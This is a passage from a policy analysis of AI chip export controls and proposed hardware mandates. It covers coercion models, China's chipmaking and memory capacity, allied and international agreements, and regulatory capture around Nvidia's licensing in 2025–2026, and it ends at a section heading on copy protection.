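BIS's power over rented computing time can still be challenged, because for nearly twenty years the agency did not count supplying cloud computing power as an export, according to Mondaq's *House Passes Remote Access Security Act to Limit Adversaries' Remote Access*. The November rule works around this by attaching the licence to the chips.

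The Remote Access Security Act would let BIS regulate foreign access to controlled hardware through the internet or a cloud service, as Latham & Watkins' *What the Remote Access Security Act Means for Export Controls Compliance Programs* explains. BIS could then impose duties on the operator directly, without waiting for it to buy more chips. The act could also reach Chinese companies that rent accelerators in the United States, which the November rule appears not to cover because no chip is exported. The Institute for Security and Technology's *A Changing Export Control Landscape* describes the bill as covering some foreign access to computers in the United States, and predicts that operators will need bank-style customer checks.

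The Bureau of Industry and Security's January 2026 licensing policy for H200-class chips requires Chinese buyers to screen their own remote users. American officials would find it hard to check compliance in China, whereas they can inspect a data centre in Texas.

The House passed the Remote Access Security Act on 12 January 2026. Two Republican and two Democratic senators back the Senate version, but the Senate had not passed the bill by 17 November. Like the Chip Security Act, it will lapse if the current Congress does not pass it.

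## Suppliers outside the reach of allied governments

Every rule on chips, tools or rented computing time leaves buyers free to turn to suppliers it does not bind. For AI hardware, nearly all of those suppliers are in China. A rule can cover 95 percent of a market and still give a government little power over a buyer if the other 5 percent meets the buyer's needs well enough. *Economic Power in International Trade* (2026) states the general principle that power in a trading relationship belongs to the side that can better do without the other.

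Market share is only a rough guide to how well a buyer can manage without a supplier. *Artificial Intelligence as an Economic, Environmental, Geopolitical, and Social Transformation* (2026) adds switching costs, inventories, and the time it takes to approve a new supplier or build new capacity. If a supplier refuses to sell, a buyer with two years of stock can keep going for two years and may find another supplier in that time. Buyers and suppliers can also work on alternatives in advance, according to *Comment on Putting Economics Back into Geoeconomics* (2026).

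### How leverage falls as an outside supplier grows

*A Theory of Economic Coercion and Fragmentation* (Clayton, Maggiori and Schreger, 2026) has the best worked-out model of this kind of coercion. A powerful country, the hegemon, threatens to cut foreign firms off from its supplies unless they do what it asks. The firms comply as long as they would lose less by complying than by being cut off, so the loss from a cut-off limits what the hegemon can demand.

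The central formula gives the rise in the price of a set of imported inputs when the hegemon withdraws its share:

price after ÷ price before = (1 / (1 − ω))^(1 / (σ − 1))

Here ω is the share of the imports that the hegemon controls. The elasticity of substitution, σ, measures how easily buyers can replace one supplier's product with another's. Clayton and colleagues use 6 for goods and 1.78 for financial services. Nobody has a good estimate for accelerators, so the middle column assumes a value of 3.

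| Share the hegemon controls | Price rises by a factor of (σ = 6) | (σ = 3) | (σ = 1.78) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 99% | 2.5 | 10 | 370 |
| 95% | 1.8 | 4.5 | 47 |
| 90% | 1.6 | 3.2 | 19 |
| 85% | 1.5 | 2.6 | 11 |
| 50% | 1.1 | 1.4 | 2.4 |

Suppose a cloud company in Brazil has $100 million to spend on accelerators and is refused permission to import those the rule covers. Under the middle column, if the rule covers 99 percent of what the company could import, it can still get the computing power that $10 million used to buy. If an outside supplier has 10 percent of the market instead of 1 percent, that amount more than triples, to what $32 million used to buy.

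The early losses matter most. In the middle column, a fall in the controlled share from 95 to 85 percent weakens the threat about as much as a fall from 85 to 50. A real example comes from finance. *Geoeconomic Pressure*, by Clayton, Coppola and colleagues, estimates that the share of Russia's imported financial services controlled by the United States and its allies fell from 94 to 84 percent before the 2022 invasion of Ukraine. That roughly halved their financial power over Russia, which helps explain why the sanctions had a muted effect.

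The model should be applied to chips with care, because Clayton and colleagues assume that the target country is small and prices stay constant, so the outside supplier can sell it as much as it wants. Suppose that a Chinese supplier has 100,000 accelerators to spare. It could fill an order for 10,000, but only a tenth of an order for a million. The supplier can therefore offset the rule's effect on a small buyer while barely helping a large one. China is the largest buyer that the controls target, so the quantity its own industry can make matters more than the price.

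### Advanced chips without EUV machines

SMIC makes China's most advanced chips with the older lithography machines it was able to buy. According to Lee's *Huawei Kirin 9030 shows SMIC's 7nm gains and ongoing efficiency gap* (2026), a teardown of Huawei's Kirin 9030 phone processor showed that SMIC's N+3 process fits circuits more densely than before but remains well behind global competitors in efficiency. Lee puts N+3 in the 7-nanometre class, while the Turkish newspaper Yeni Akit puts it in the 5-nanometre class in *SMIC, fason çip üretiminde TSMC ve Samsung'un ardından üçüncü sırada* (2026). These labels follow no common standard, so the efficiency gap is the better measure of how far SMIC is behind.

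*SMIC posts record $3B quarter and hikes wafer prices* (James, 2026) reports that SMIC used 93.7 percent of its capacity in the second quarter of 2026 and raised its prices. *SMIC's Q3 net profit more than doubles as domestic chip substitution accelerates* (Global Times, 2026), a Chinese state media report, puts third-quarter revenue at a record $3.19 billion, 90.8 percent of it from China. But these figures are weak evidence about accelerators. SMIC's co-chief executive credited the unexpectedly strong third quarter to power, memory and controller chips, and TrendForce attributed part of the second quarter's growth to early orders from PC and notebook makers.

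Estimates of SMIC's advanced output differ widely. 3DTested's *China's chip champions ramp up production of AI accelerators at domestic fabs* (2025) gives a projection of 60,000 advanced wafers a month in 2026 and 80,000 in 2027. If each wafer holds 65 large dies and 40 percent of them work, one month's 60,000 wafers would yield about 1.6 million AI dies. Huawei planned to make that many in the whole of 2026, according to IEEE ComSoc's *Huawei to Double Output of Ascend AI chips in 2026* (2025), which summarises a Bloomberg report. Phone processors take some of these wafers, and the projection may include older processes or be too high.

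SMIC is also slower than TSMC. Tom's Hardware's *Huawei expects $12 billion in AI chip revenue this year* reports JP Morgan's estimate that an Ascend processor takes about eight months from the start of the wafer to the packaged chip, compared with three months for similar processes at TSMC. A plant that starts 10,000 wafers a month would therefore have 80,000 in progress instead of 30,000. If Huawei finds a fault in a design, it also has to wait much longer for corrected chips.

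China still depends on ASML for lithography, although it makes some machines of its own. The Shanghai toolmaker SMEE recently exhibited a model of a new "dry" lithography machine, which has no water between the lens and the wafer. SMEE says that its machines on production lines have helped to process more than 10 million wafers. The best dry machines have a numerical aperture of about 0.93, so the formula for the finest line gives about 62 nanometres in one exposure, compared with 43 for immersion machines and 12 for EUV. Dry machines could print the coarser layers of a chip and free immersion machines for the finer ones.

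Reuters reported in December 2025 that a team in Shenzhen that included former ASML engineers had built a prototype EUV machine. It generated EUV light but had not made working chips. The government was aiming for working chips by 2028, but people close to the project thought 2030 was more realistic. Even if the prototype makes working chips by 2030, reliable production could take many more years, as it did for ASML after its first prototypes.

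### Accelerators and the memory they need

Huawei shipped about 507,000 Ascend accelerators in 2024 and was on course for 805,000 in 2025, according to estimates by the research firm SemiAnalysis reported in The Decoder's *Huawei's AI chip production boom reportedly faces a critical shortage*. Much of that output used dies that TSMC had made for Sophgo. Bloomberg reported that Huawei planned to make about 600,000 of its 910C model in 2026, roughly double the year before. Huawei has since brought its Ascend 960DT forward by three quarters to early 2027, according to the state media article *China's chip push gains momentum as breakthroughs spread* (Ma, 2026).

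Other Chinese designers are growing too. Cambricon targeted 500,000 chips for 2026, according to Tom's Hardware's *Cambricon targets 500,000 AI chips in 2026*. Liang and Li (2026), in *China's AI chip race leaves 15 chipmakers chasing SMIC's 7nm capacity*, count fifteen companies competing for SMIC's lines and consider manufacturing a more immediate constraint than design. So many finished designs suggest that design software is not holding China back at present, although most of it still comes from Synopsys, Cadence and Siemens. A lasting cut-off from these suppliers would hurt future designs, particularly if SMIC's processes became harder to design for.

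Domestic high-bandwidth memory (HBM) is the weakest part of the Chinese chain. Tom's Hardware names CXMT as Huawei's partner for its own HBM, which is meant to reach up to 1.6 terabytes a second, but doubts remain about how fast CXMT can increase production. If 1.6 terabytes a second is the total for a processor, it is a fifth of a Blackwell GPU's memory bandwidth. CXMT most recently announced two 24-gigabit chips of a low-power memory type common in phones. They show progress in ordinary DRAM but don't show that the company can stack it into HBM.

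### Which layer limits Chinese output

Epoch AI identifies memory as the limit on Huawei's output. It estimates that Huawei will produce less than 4 percent as much AI computing power as Nvidia in 2026, even with stockpiled and smuggled high-bandwidth memory (HBM) and slower substitutes. With Chinese HBM alone, Huawei's output could stay around 1 percent of Nvidia's through 2028. If so, most of Huawei's present output depends on memory that China cannot yet make.

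Liang and Li's view that SMIC is the constraint may be compatible with memory also being one. Huawei had a large stock of foreign dies, so it ran short of memory first. A smaller designer without such a stock also has to find wafers, and Cambricon competes with Huawei for them. Memory probably limits how many good accelerators China can make in total, while SMIC's allocation of wafers strongly affects which companies make them. More wafers would still help designers whose chips use ordinary memory.

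The memory limit should ease by 2030. Epoch AI expects that by then the main constraint will be the weaker performance of Huawei's chips, and that Huawei will still be three to four years behind Nvidia. SMIC's manufacturing would then matter more, because Nvidia can use denser processes that Huawei cannot get.

Huawei's output can grow while its share falls, just as SMIC's revenue grew in 2025 while its share fell. *How Much Progress Has There Been in NVIDIA Datacenter GPUs?* (2026) cites estimates that Huawei's production was 5.3 percent of Nvidia's in 2025 and will be 2.2 percent in 2027. If Nvidia's production grew fivefold in those two years, Huawei's would roughly double.

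### Whether controls cause substitution

Nvidia's CEO, Jensen Huang, argued for years that keeping American chipmakers out of China helped their Chinese rivals. According to the Los Angeles Times article *Why is Nvidia's CEO lobbying Republicans on AI chip sales to China?*, he told reporters in December 2025 that the restrictions had not slowed China's progress in AI and that China would not accept degraded chips. He also said that Nvidia's Chinese market share had dropped to zero. Republican senator John Kennedy, who skipped a meeting with Huang, pointed out that Nvidia had a lot of money at stake.

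Independent evidence supports part of Huang's argument. Clayton and two co-authors used language models to analyse what companies told investors about export controls. *Understanding Geoeconomics in a Volatile World* (Clayton, Maggiori and Schreger, 2026) reports that Chinese firms responded to the chip controls with more domestic research and development. SMIC and Huawei also gained customers who would otherwise have bought from TSMC and Nvidia. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* cites a game-theoretic model by Yoon and colleagues in which very strict controls speed up a rival's innovation and very lenient ones let evasion continue.

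The opposing view is that China would have pursued self-sufficiency anyway, and the best evidence for it is Beijing's response when Washington relaxed its policy. In December 2025, President Trump agreed to let Nvidia sell the H200 to approved Chinese customers. Beijing then restricted imports to encourage the use of Chinese chips. About 600,000 H200s were waiting in Hong Kong for permission to enter the mainland, according to a Reuters report cited in Financial Express' *Has Nvidia stopped US-approved H200 shipments to China* (2026). That equals Huawei's entire planned 2026 output of the 910C, a somewhat slower chip. If Beijing had only wanted as much computing power as possible, it would have let the H200s in.

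Chinese companies were keener on the chips than their government was, and several large internet firms each obtained about 10,000 H200s. Nvidia said in August 2026 that its revenue from Chinese data centres was near zero, as The Standard reports. In the quarter that ended on 25 October, however, it sold China $2.4 billion of licensed Hopper products, the family that includes the H200. It stopped shipping them by 17 November without giving a reason, according to The Straits Times' *Nvidia stops selling AI chips to China despite US approval*, so this revenue is probably near zero again in the present quarter. The $2.4 billion cannot have paid for most of the chips in Hong Kong, since the price would then have been only $4,000 each.

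Chinese developers' renting of chips abroad is further evidence that they still preferred Nvidia's hardware where they could get it. The investment bank Jefferies forecast that the November 2026 rule could cost Nvidia $44 billion to $62 billion of data-centre revenue in the following year, according to The Vanguard USA's *Nvidia Stops Shipping Licensed H200 Chips to China* (2026). Nvidia expects no loss, because other customers are waiting. Jefferies' estimate also includes buyers with no link to China, but it is about four to five times the $12 billion that Huawei expected from AI chips in 2026.

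The H200 episode does not refute Huang, because it came three years after the first controls. By then Beijing had good reason to distrust American supply and a domestic industry to protect, and the chip on offer was two generations old. Nobody can observe what China would have done without the controls. Most plausibly, Beijing already wanted its own industry, and the controls led Chinese companies, which had preferred Nvidia, to fund domestic suppliers and order from them. The controls also denied those suppliers the machines and memory they needed to grow quickly. This second effect looks larger so far, since Huawei's output is still a few percent of Nvidia's.

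The balance could change over a longer period. *How Much Progress Has There Been in NVIDIA Datacenter GPUs?* compares chip controls with Britain's ban on exporting textile machinery, which failed to stop the technology from reaching the United States and continental Europe. This precedent supports Huang's view only in the long run. Controls that delay a rival by five years may still be useful to a government that needs those years, but a hardware mandate meant to last for decades cannot rely on that delay.

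### What this does to a hardware mandate

Export controls keep chips from buyers who want them. A hardware mandate depends on buyers continuing to choose chips with a function that some of them dislike. A buyer will put up with it as long as

c < v − u

where v is what the compliant chips are worth to him, u is what the best uncovered chips are worth for the same money, and c is the cost to him of the function. Suppose a data centre would earn $1 billion a year with Nvidia's chips and $600 million with Huawei's. Its owner would switch only if avoiding the function were worth more than $400 million a year. For an ordinary cloud company, a location check comes nowhere near that. A function that let a foreign government switch the chips off might, especially for a defence ministry.

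As outside chips improve, u rises and even less intrusive functions drive buyers away. Buyers with the most to hide or the most to fear from the American government leave first.

Suspicion adds to c even if the function works as promised. In July 2025 China's internet regulator summoned Nvidia over alleged backdoors in the H20, a slower chip made for the Chinese market, and referred to American proposals for location tracking. Nvidia denied that its chips contained backdoors. A mandate would make that denial harder to believe, because the chips really would contain a function that the American government had demanded. Publishing the design and letting foreign laboratories test it would reassure some buyers, but Beijing would still have a convenient reason to tell Chinese companies to buy from Huawei.

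Few buyers outside China can get Chinese AI chips yet, because Chinese demand absorbs most of the supply. If Huawei exported a tenth of its planned 600,000 Ascend 910Cs, those chips would equal about 26,000 to 60,000 H100s, depending on which comparison of the two chips is right. If they were spread over several countries, no country would have enough for a large training cluster. But a state-backed supplier can sell at a loss and concentrate its sales on a few chosen customers.

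### Bringing allies in

Allied governments can shrink the outside supply by joining a rule. In the leverage model, the last ally to join can matter far more than its size suggests. Suppose that American firms supply 50 percent of a certain kind of chipmaking tool, Dutch firms 30, Japanese firms 15 and others 5, and that σ is 3. An American ban alone raises a Chinese plant's costs for the tool by a factor of 1.4. If the Dutch join, the factor rises to 2.2. If the Japanese then join too, it rises to 4.5, so Japan's joining doubles the cost even though its firms supply only 15 percent of the tools. Japan could therefore ask for a lot in return for joining, and its firms would lose the most profitable sales if it joined.

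This applies only to tools that can replace one another. As σ approaches 1, the model gives the supplier of even a small input nearly complete power. ASML is close to that position in EUV, so one ally's cooperation is enough there.

Pressure on allies that buy the hardware can drive them to look for alternatives. Clayton and colleagues find that a hegemon can gain by credibly limiting its own use of threats, because other countries then have less reason to build replacements. For a hardware mandate, that would mean writing into law what the required function may be used for and giving allied governments a say in any change. If an American president could use the function in a trade dispute, Europe would have a good reason to fund its own accelerators, which would be much better than Huawei's because European designers can order from TSMC.

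### An agreement with China

Allied governments cannot regulate SMIC, Huawei or CXMT, but the Chinese government can, and China's supply chain is also concentrated. SMIC is the only Chinese foundry that makes 7-nanometre-class chips in volume, although Huawei is building plants that could rival it. CXMT is China's best prospect for making its own high-bandwidth memory. Chinese rules on perhaps three companies could therefore cover most of the dies and memory for the country's accelerators, which is about as few companies as the United States and its allies would need to regulate elsewhere.

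*How to Catch a GPU* (2026) describes how an international agreement could use this concentration. Parties would track chips from the factory, refuse transfers to countries outside the agreement, and halt production at any plant that inspectors could not monitor. The halt's effectiveness depends on how much computing power the agreement treats as dangerous. Plants that make leading AI chips are currently too large and complex to hide. If much smaller amounts of computing power became dangerous, a small hidden plant might make enough chips, though inspectors would probably still find it more easily than a hidden data centre of the same significance.

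A draft treaty, *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), would start by monitoring HBM, logic dies, packaging and server assembly, along with key inputs such as EUV machines. A particular concern in its notes is that a country could join, build up its own chip supply chain under the agreement, and then withdraw, keeping plants that could go on making chips for many years. If monitoring failed, the fallback would be a ban on all new AI chips.

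China would have little reason to accept limits that fixed its output at a few percent of Nvidia's. It would probably ask in return for better chips or tools, which the present controls are meant to deny it. The allies might offer chips rather than machines, since chips wear out, while machines would let China make more chips. But the shipments stuck in Hong Kong suggest that Beijing would rather have the machines. In November 2026 it responded to the new American export rule by promising countermeasures.

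## Regulators that depend on the few firms they regulate

A government can also lose control of a rule at home through regulatory capture, in which the regulator gradually comes to serve the interests of the firms it regulates. When a rule applies to six chip designers, officials can get to know each company well, but each company also has a large stake in the rule and easy access to the people who write it.

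### Why a small group has more influence

Supervision is easier when there are fewer firms. An agency with 60 inspectors could assign ten to each of six designers, but would have only one for every five firms if it had to watch 300 small cloud companies. The drawback is that an inspector who has spent years on accelerator firmware would be inspecting all of the perhaps six companies that would pay well for his skill.

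The economist George Stigler argued in *The Theory of Economic Regulation* (1971) that industries often want regulation, because the state can give them subsidies, fixed prices and barriers against new competitors. Politicians supply these in return for votes and money. Mancur Olson had explained in *The Logic of Collective Action* (1965) why small groups tend to win such contests. If a rule would cost an industry V and a campaign against it costs C, a firm that bears a share s of the cost will pay for the campaign by itself when

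s × V > C

Suppose a mandate would cost chip designers $1 billion and a campaign to defeat it would cost $5 million. A designer that bears 65 percent of the mandate's cost would save $650 million, so it would fund the whole campaign alone. Even a designer that bears 1 percent would save $10 million, twice the cost of the campaign. If the public would gain $1 billion from the mandate, each American would gain about $3, which is too little to justify spending a week studying firmware.

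Regulators also rely on firms for facts. Jean-Jacques Laffont and Jean Tirole modelled this in *The Politics of Government Decision-Making* (1991). In their model a firm knows its own costs, an agency sometimes discovers them, and the legislature knows only what the agency reports. If the legislature wrongly believes that the costs are high, the firm gets softer terms, worth R to it. The firm would therefore spend up to R to keep the agency's officials quiet, perhaps by offering them jobs later. Such favours are wasteful, so suppose the firm must spend 1 + λ dollars to give an official one dollar's worth. To keep officials honest, the legislature must make an honest report worth at least

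R / (1 + λ)

to them. If R is $100 million and a tenth of what the firm spends reaches the official, the reward has to be $10 million, which no civil servant will get. The alternative is to reduce R, by writing rules that depend less on facts only the firm knows. BIS's foundry rule has this advantage, because it relies on the manufacturing generation instead of a chip's performance.

### Telling capture from influence

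Officials may change a rule because the company that complained was right. In *Preventing Regulatory Capture* (2014), Daniel Carpenter and David Moss therefore expect anyone who alleges capture to provide an account of the public interest that others can dispute, evidence that policy moved away from that interest towards the industry's, and evidence that the industry sought the change and did something that could plausibly have caused it. The change also has to be consistent or repeated.

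Regulatory capture is strong if the public would be better off without the regulation, and weak if the regulation still does some good, but less than it should. Carpenter also describes a "corrosive" form, in which firms weaken rules instead of using them to keep out rivals. Corrosive capture is the more likely danger for export controls, because they cost Nvidia sales.

### Lobbying and access

Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang used to consider government affairs trivial, according to two former employees cited in The New York Times' *Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang wins US chip sales reversal, boosts AI dominance*. In April 2025, the Trump administration stopped sales of Nvidia's H20 chip to China. In July, Huang argued in the Oval Office that America was giving up the Chinese market to local rivals, and within days Nvidia said the administration was reversing its decision. Officials linked the reversal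 to a trade deal over rare-earth magnets (Mukherjee, 2025, *How Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang won over Trump*), so lobbying may not have been the main cause.

On 3 December 2025 Huang met Trump again and then met Republican senators on the Banking Committee without the Democrats, the Los Angeles Times reported. The same day, Bloomberg reported that Congress planned to drop limits on Nvidia's and AMD's foreign sales from the annual defence bill, and called this a win for Nvidia's lobbying. Korea JoongAng Daily's *Congress moves to limit advanced chip exports to China* (2025) relays Bloomberg's report and adds that on 4 December six senators from both parties introduced a bill to bar officials, for at least 30 months, from licensing more powerful chips for China than those already permitted. Trump agreed to the H200 sales that month anyway.

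Licensing records released in November 2026 show that the Commerce Department had approved nearly 880,000 Nvidia and AMD chips for Chinese buyers by 11 May, according to Lau and colleagues. Tencent was to get 150,000 and Alibaba 75,000. Both are now on the Pentagon's list of Chinese military companies.

A lobbying budget would show little of this influence, because Huang made the case in person. The best-known payment is a $25 million gift toward the ballroom Trump is building at the White House. WXXI News' *Lawmakers describe 'willful blindness' by Nvidia's Huang about national security* (2026) reports that Huang told two House committees the White House had asked for the gift and that he considered it an honour to contribute. Representative Gregory Meeks, the senior Democrat on the Foreign Affairs Committee, said that by Huang's account Trump had asked personally (AFP's *Nvidia's Huang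 said Trump solicited donation for ballroom*).

IBTimes UK's *NVIDIA CEO Says White House Asked for $25M Ballroom Gift* (2026) reports that documents date the pledge to October 2025, after the H20 licences and before the H200 decision, and that Nvidia had asked to stay anonymous. Nvidia says the gift had nothing to do with its business interests, and no public evidence shows an exchange. If the White House started the conversation, the gift is also a poor example of regulatory capture, which requires the industry to seek influence. The worry is instead that a company will feel it has to pay when the president asks it for money while his officials decide on its licences.

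Critics also question how the Commerce Department handled Megaspeed. Lau and colleagues cite a New York Times report that agents had been investigating Megaspeed for months when Nvidia's lawyers contacted them, and that the case then went to the Justice Department. Commerce says it followed proper procedure. The transfer may not have helped anyone, because the Justice Department is now running a criminal investigation. House Democrats are examining whether Nvidia holdings associated with Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick's family influenced his decisions.

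### What officials have to take on trust

In March 2026 the Semiconductor Industry Association, to which Nvidia belongs, opposed the Chip Security Act and called its requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible". Representative Bill Foster, one of the bill's sponsors, says Nvidia's representatives told him privately that the company could of course meet the requirements, but never put this in writing. Nvidia did not respond to requests for comment, according to Infobae, which relays an interview with MIT Technology Review. Foster wants the bill to pass, so he may remember the talks in a way that favors it.

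Both statements could be accurate. The association represents companies with fewer engineers than Nvidia, and a check that one firm can build may still be untested on millions of chips. But Nvidia's Fleet Intelligence software could already estimate a chip's location, so at least Nvidia could do some form of location check. In Laffont and Tirole's model, R would be how much any delay resulting from the association's doubts was worth to chipmakers.

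The government also had to rely on Nvidia for facts about smuggling. According to CBS News, Huang told Bloomberg on 20 November 2025 that Nvidia had repeatedly tested data centres around the world and found no diversion. Nvidia had put Megaspeed on its no-sell list five months earlier. That listing does not prove diversion, and Huang told the House committees that he did not know why Nvidia had stopped selling to the company. Dan Traficonte, who studies US-China technology competition at Northeastern University, thought Huang's testimony was careful rather than disingenuous, and said Megaspeed could have evaded honest checks. Even so, people outside Nvidia could not weigh the listing against Huang's denial until the listing became public a year later.

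### The government's share of sales

In August 2025 Trump said Nvidia and AMD would pay the government 15 percent of their revenue from high-end chips sold to China in return for export approvals. The share for the H200 is 25 percent. The New Republic's *Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang Drops Bombshell About His Ballroom Donation* reports that, according to Meeks, Huang testified that Trump had first pressed him for 50 percent.

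The government's share of these sales has been small so far. Nvidia earned about $60 million under the first H20 licences, and 15 percent of that is $9 million. If the 25 percent share applied to all $2.4 billion of the Hopper chips Nvidia sold to China in the quarter that ended in October 2026, the government would get $600 million, less than 0.01 percent of its annual spending. If all 880,000 approved chips had sold for a hypothetical $20,000 each, a 25 percent share would have been $4.4 billion, but most did not sell, largely because Beijing restricted imports.

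Even a small share gives the government a financial reason to approve licences, because it earns money only when it approves one. An ordinary application fee would not have this effect, since applicants would pay it whether or not they got a licence.

President Trump may also have a personal stake. His disclosed Nvidia holdings were worth between $12.5 million and $58 million at the end of 2025, up from at most $1.3 million a year earlier, according to *Why Donald Trump believed he needed to get Jensen Huang back*, an Associated Press report published by WFTV. The White House says outside institutions manage the portfolio with computer models that copy market indexes, and that neither he nor his family can influence it.

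### An economy exposed to one share price

Nvidia's importance to the stock market became a political issue when Huang lost his job. The sequence, from IBTimes UK's *Trump Reportedly Joined NVIDIA Board Call* and Lau and colleagues, was:

| Date in 2026 | Event |
|---|---|
| 29 October | The New York Times reports that US intelligence officials consider a former Megaspeed executive close to Huang a Chinese intelligence asset |
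| 12 November | Nvidia announces Huang's resignation |
| 17 November | Nvidia's chairman says the directors do not intend to bring him back |
| 23 November | Nvidia announces his return, after a unanimous board vote the day before |
| 1 December | Huang answers two House committees' questions for nearly 12 hours |
| 3 December | Huang testifies in public before the Senate Banking Committee |

China denies that the executive was a spy. Huang says he did not believe she was one and that he gave her no sensitive information. On 12 November the attorney general said the Justice Department had not reached a conclusion.

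Nvidia lost roughly $1 trillion in market value in the days after Jensen Huang resigned. On the day it announced his return, its shares rose by almost a third and the S&P 500, an index of large American companies, gained 4.7 percent. If Nvidia had made up 7 percent of the index before that day, its rise would account for about 2.2 of those points and other companies for the rest. Shares of CoreWeave and Nebius, two neoclouds in which Nvidia has invested, also surged, according to The Korea Times' *Jensen Huang returns to Nvidia, vows to be 'a better CEO'* (2026).

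Trump lobbied Nvidia's directors throughout the 11 days between the two announcements. He told CNBC that he had convinced them and that falling AI stocks had helped him make his case. He also worried that a Chinese company might hire Huang. He acted despite concerns in his own national security agencies, according to a New York Times report quoted in Political Wire's *Trump Directed Effort to Reinstate Nvidia Chief* (2026). Nvidia said its board had received input from senior levels of the government and was confident that Huang's return posed no national security risk (Mollman, *Donald Trump's Role in Jensen Huang's Reinstatement Under Scrutiny*, 2026). Huang denies that Trump pressured the board. He also told the Senate that he did not believe Trump expected anything in return, according to The Straits Times' *Takeaways from Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang's grilling by US senators*.

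In this episode the government had at least as much influence over the company as the reverse. John Coffee, a specialist in corporate governance at Columbia Law School, told Bloomberg that the White House appeared to be running the board (Boyle, Green and Trentmann, in *Nvidia's board was no match for Trump or powerful backers*). But a chief executive who owes his job to the president is not necessarily easier for BIS to regulate. He may find it safer to satisfy the White House than the officials who enforce export law, and those officials know whom the president supports.

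Dependence also makes severe penalties less believable. The government could fine Nvidia several hundred million dollars without alarming investors. Barring it from exporting or forcing out its chief executive could hurt millions of people's savings, and the company knows this. Trump considered breaking up Nvidia to create competition, but said in July 2025 that he had found out it was "not easy in that business".

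### The November rule as counter-evidence

Three days after Huang's resignation, BIS announced the rule that limits Chinese companies' use of rented chips abroad. Nvidia expects no loss from the rule, but Jefferies forecasts that it could cost the company tens of billions of dollars. A fully captured government would have been very unlikely to adopt it.

BIS (2026) described the rule as "written by and at the direction of" the Treasury Department and the National Security Council, which is unusual wording for an agency's own rule. WilmerHale takes the phrase as a sign that the government was split over whether to issue the rule. BIS, which deals with chip exporters every day, may have been more reluctant than officials who deal with them less often. Alternatively, BIS may only have wanted industry to blame other departments.

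The timing weakens the rule as evidence. It came out when Nvidia had no permanent chief executive to lobby against it, days after Democrats won control of the next Congress, and during a scandal about the problem it addressed. The rule may also raise revenue, since the government gets a share of licensed H200 sales to China but nothing when a Chinese company rents chips in Malaysia.

The 2025 decisions are easier to fit to Carpenter and Moss's account. Policy moved towards Nvidia's interest at least twice, and Nvidia worked openly for the change. But the decisions do not fit completely, because people disagree about the public interest. Huang argues that America gains when the world builds AI on American chips, and some people outside the company agree. In Townhall's *Congress Should Pass a Clean NDAA* (2026), a former congressman recalls voting in 1998 to put commercial satellites under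 arms-export rules, after which foreign manufacturers advertised satellites without American parts. Anyone who expects the same to happen with chips can support Nvidia's position in good faith.

The licence requirement for China also stayed in place, and Nvidia still could not sell its best chips there. The evidence therefore supports the claim that Nvidia strongly influenced particular decisions, and perhaps that there was weak, corrosive capture of China licensing under one administration, but not that BIS as a whole serves Nvidia. The congressional investigations may produce new evidence, although Huang testified that he had regularly deleted messages, including some with the president. He has promised to keep them from now on.

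### Auditors and open standards

Nvidia has responded with its own reforms. *Statement of Jensen Huang* (Huang, 2026) lists a chief compliance officer, a vice president of global intelligence and a board committee on national security and export controls. Huang also concedes that no company can stop smuggling alone. The compliance officer will report to both Huang and the board, according to WXXI News, and the board reversed itself on Huang within six days. These reforms may catch careless sales, but they are a weak check on the company's leadership.

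An outside auditor would be more independent, depending on who pays it. If six designers paid equal fees, the auditor would risk a sixth of its income by offending one. If fees were proportional to the computing power each designer sold, Nvidia would pay more than half. A government could avoid this dependence by collecting the fees and assigning the auditors itself, as long as the companies could not veto its choices.

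Open standards would help with the information problem. If the government published a design for a location check, university laboratories and rival chipmakers could test whether it worked, and officials would not have to rely on the industry association. Regulating several firms also helps, because officials can compare their answers and, for example, ask why Nvidia says a function will take three years when AMD says one. This comparison is impossible for EUV machines, which only ASML makes. Companies can also weaken these remedies by coordinating their answers through an association or by supplying most of the engineers on the committee that writes the standard.

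Controls on several layers of the supply chain let officials check Nvidia's sales figures against separate sources, such as suppliers' counts of dies and memory stacks. Those suppliers depend on Nvidia's orders, though, so they may be reluctant to contradict it. Controlling more layers would also do little to reduce the economy's exposure to the industry, because the share prices of chip designers and cloud companies move together.

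### Congressional review

The AI Overwatch Act, sponsored in the Senate by Republican Jim Banks and Democrat Elizabeth Warren, would check the officials who license advanced chip exports by giving Congress more oversight of those exports. Banks had it added to the Senate's defence bill in July 2026, according to WBIW's *Sen. Banks secures AI OVERWATCH Act in Senate NDAA* (2026). A later version would permanently ban selling the most advanced chips to China or giving it remote access to them. The Korea Times reports that the White House added the provisions on Chinese access through overseas data centres, without endorsing the bill.

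The public saw the May 2026 approvals of the H200 licences only when Brian Mast, the Republican chairman of the House Foreign Affairs Committee, released the records in November. If the department had been required to notify Congress before approving such sales, opponents could have objected before the chips shipped.

Companies can lobby legislators too, and Congress left the chip limits out of the defence bill in 2025. If Congress could stop a licence only by passing a resolution, the president could veto the resolution, and opponents of the licence would need two-thirds of both chambers to override the veto. A permanent ban would be harder for a company to undo in one meeting at the White House, but it would also be harder to correct if it turned out to help Huawei more than it hurt China.

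### Whether compliance protects incumbents

Stigler argued that firms sometimes gain from regulation because compliance costs fall most heavily on their small competitors. If a mandate costs every chip designer $10 million a year, a company that sells 5 million accelerators a year pays $2 for each one, while a start-up that sells 10,000 pays $1,000 for each.

This is probably a minor barrier for chip designers, since a new leading-edge design already costs hundreds of millions of dollars. The delay before BIS approves a new designer may matter more, because a foundry cannot easily ship that designer's chips in the meantime. The industry association's opposition to the Chip Security Act also suggests that the large companies do not expect the act to protect them.

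The accusation is stronger for cloud companies, because in five countries the November rule requires a licence to supply a local neocloud but not a company headquartered in the United States. American operators now have a reason to defend that exemption, whether or not it improves security. A better rule would offer the same terms to any operator that passes the same inspection.

For chip designers, the government could pay for a shared security circuit and exempt companies below a certain volume. The exemption would leave some capacity uncovered, but officials could estimate how much before they set the limit. They would also have to watch for large companies splitting their orders among several small companies.

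## Earlier mandates on a few manufacturers

Governments got small groups of manufacturers to add a function to a product, or to stop making one, long before anyone proposed this for AI chips. Video recorders, colour printers, telephone switches and encrypted telephones all gained a built-in function that governments wanted, as AI chips would under a hardware mandate. With refrigerants and drug ingredients, governments tried to cut off supply, which is closer to an export control.

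### Copy protection in video recorders

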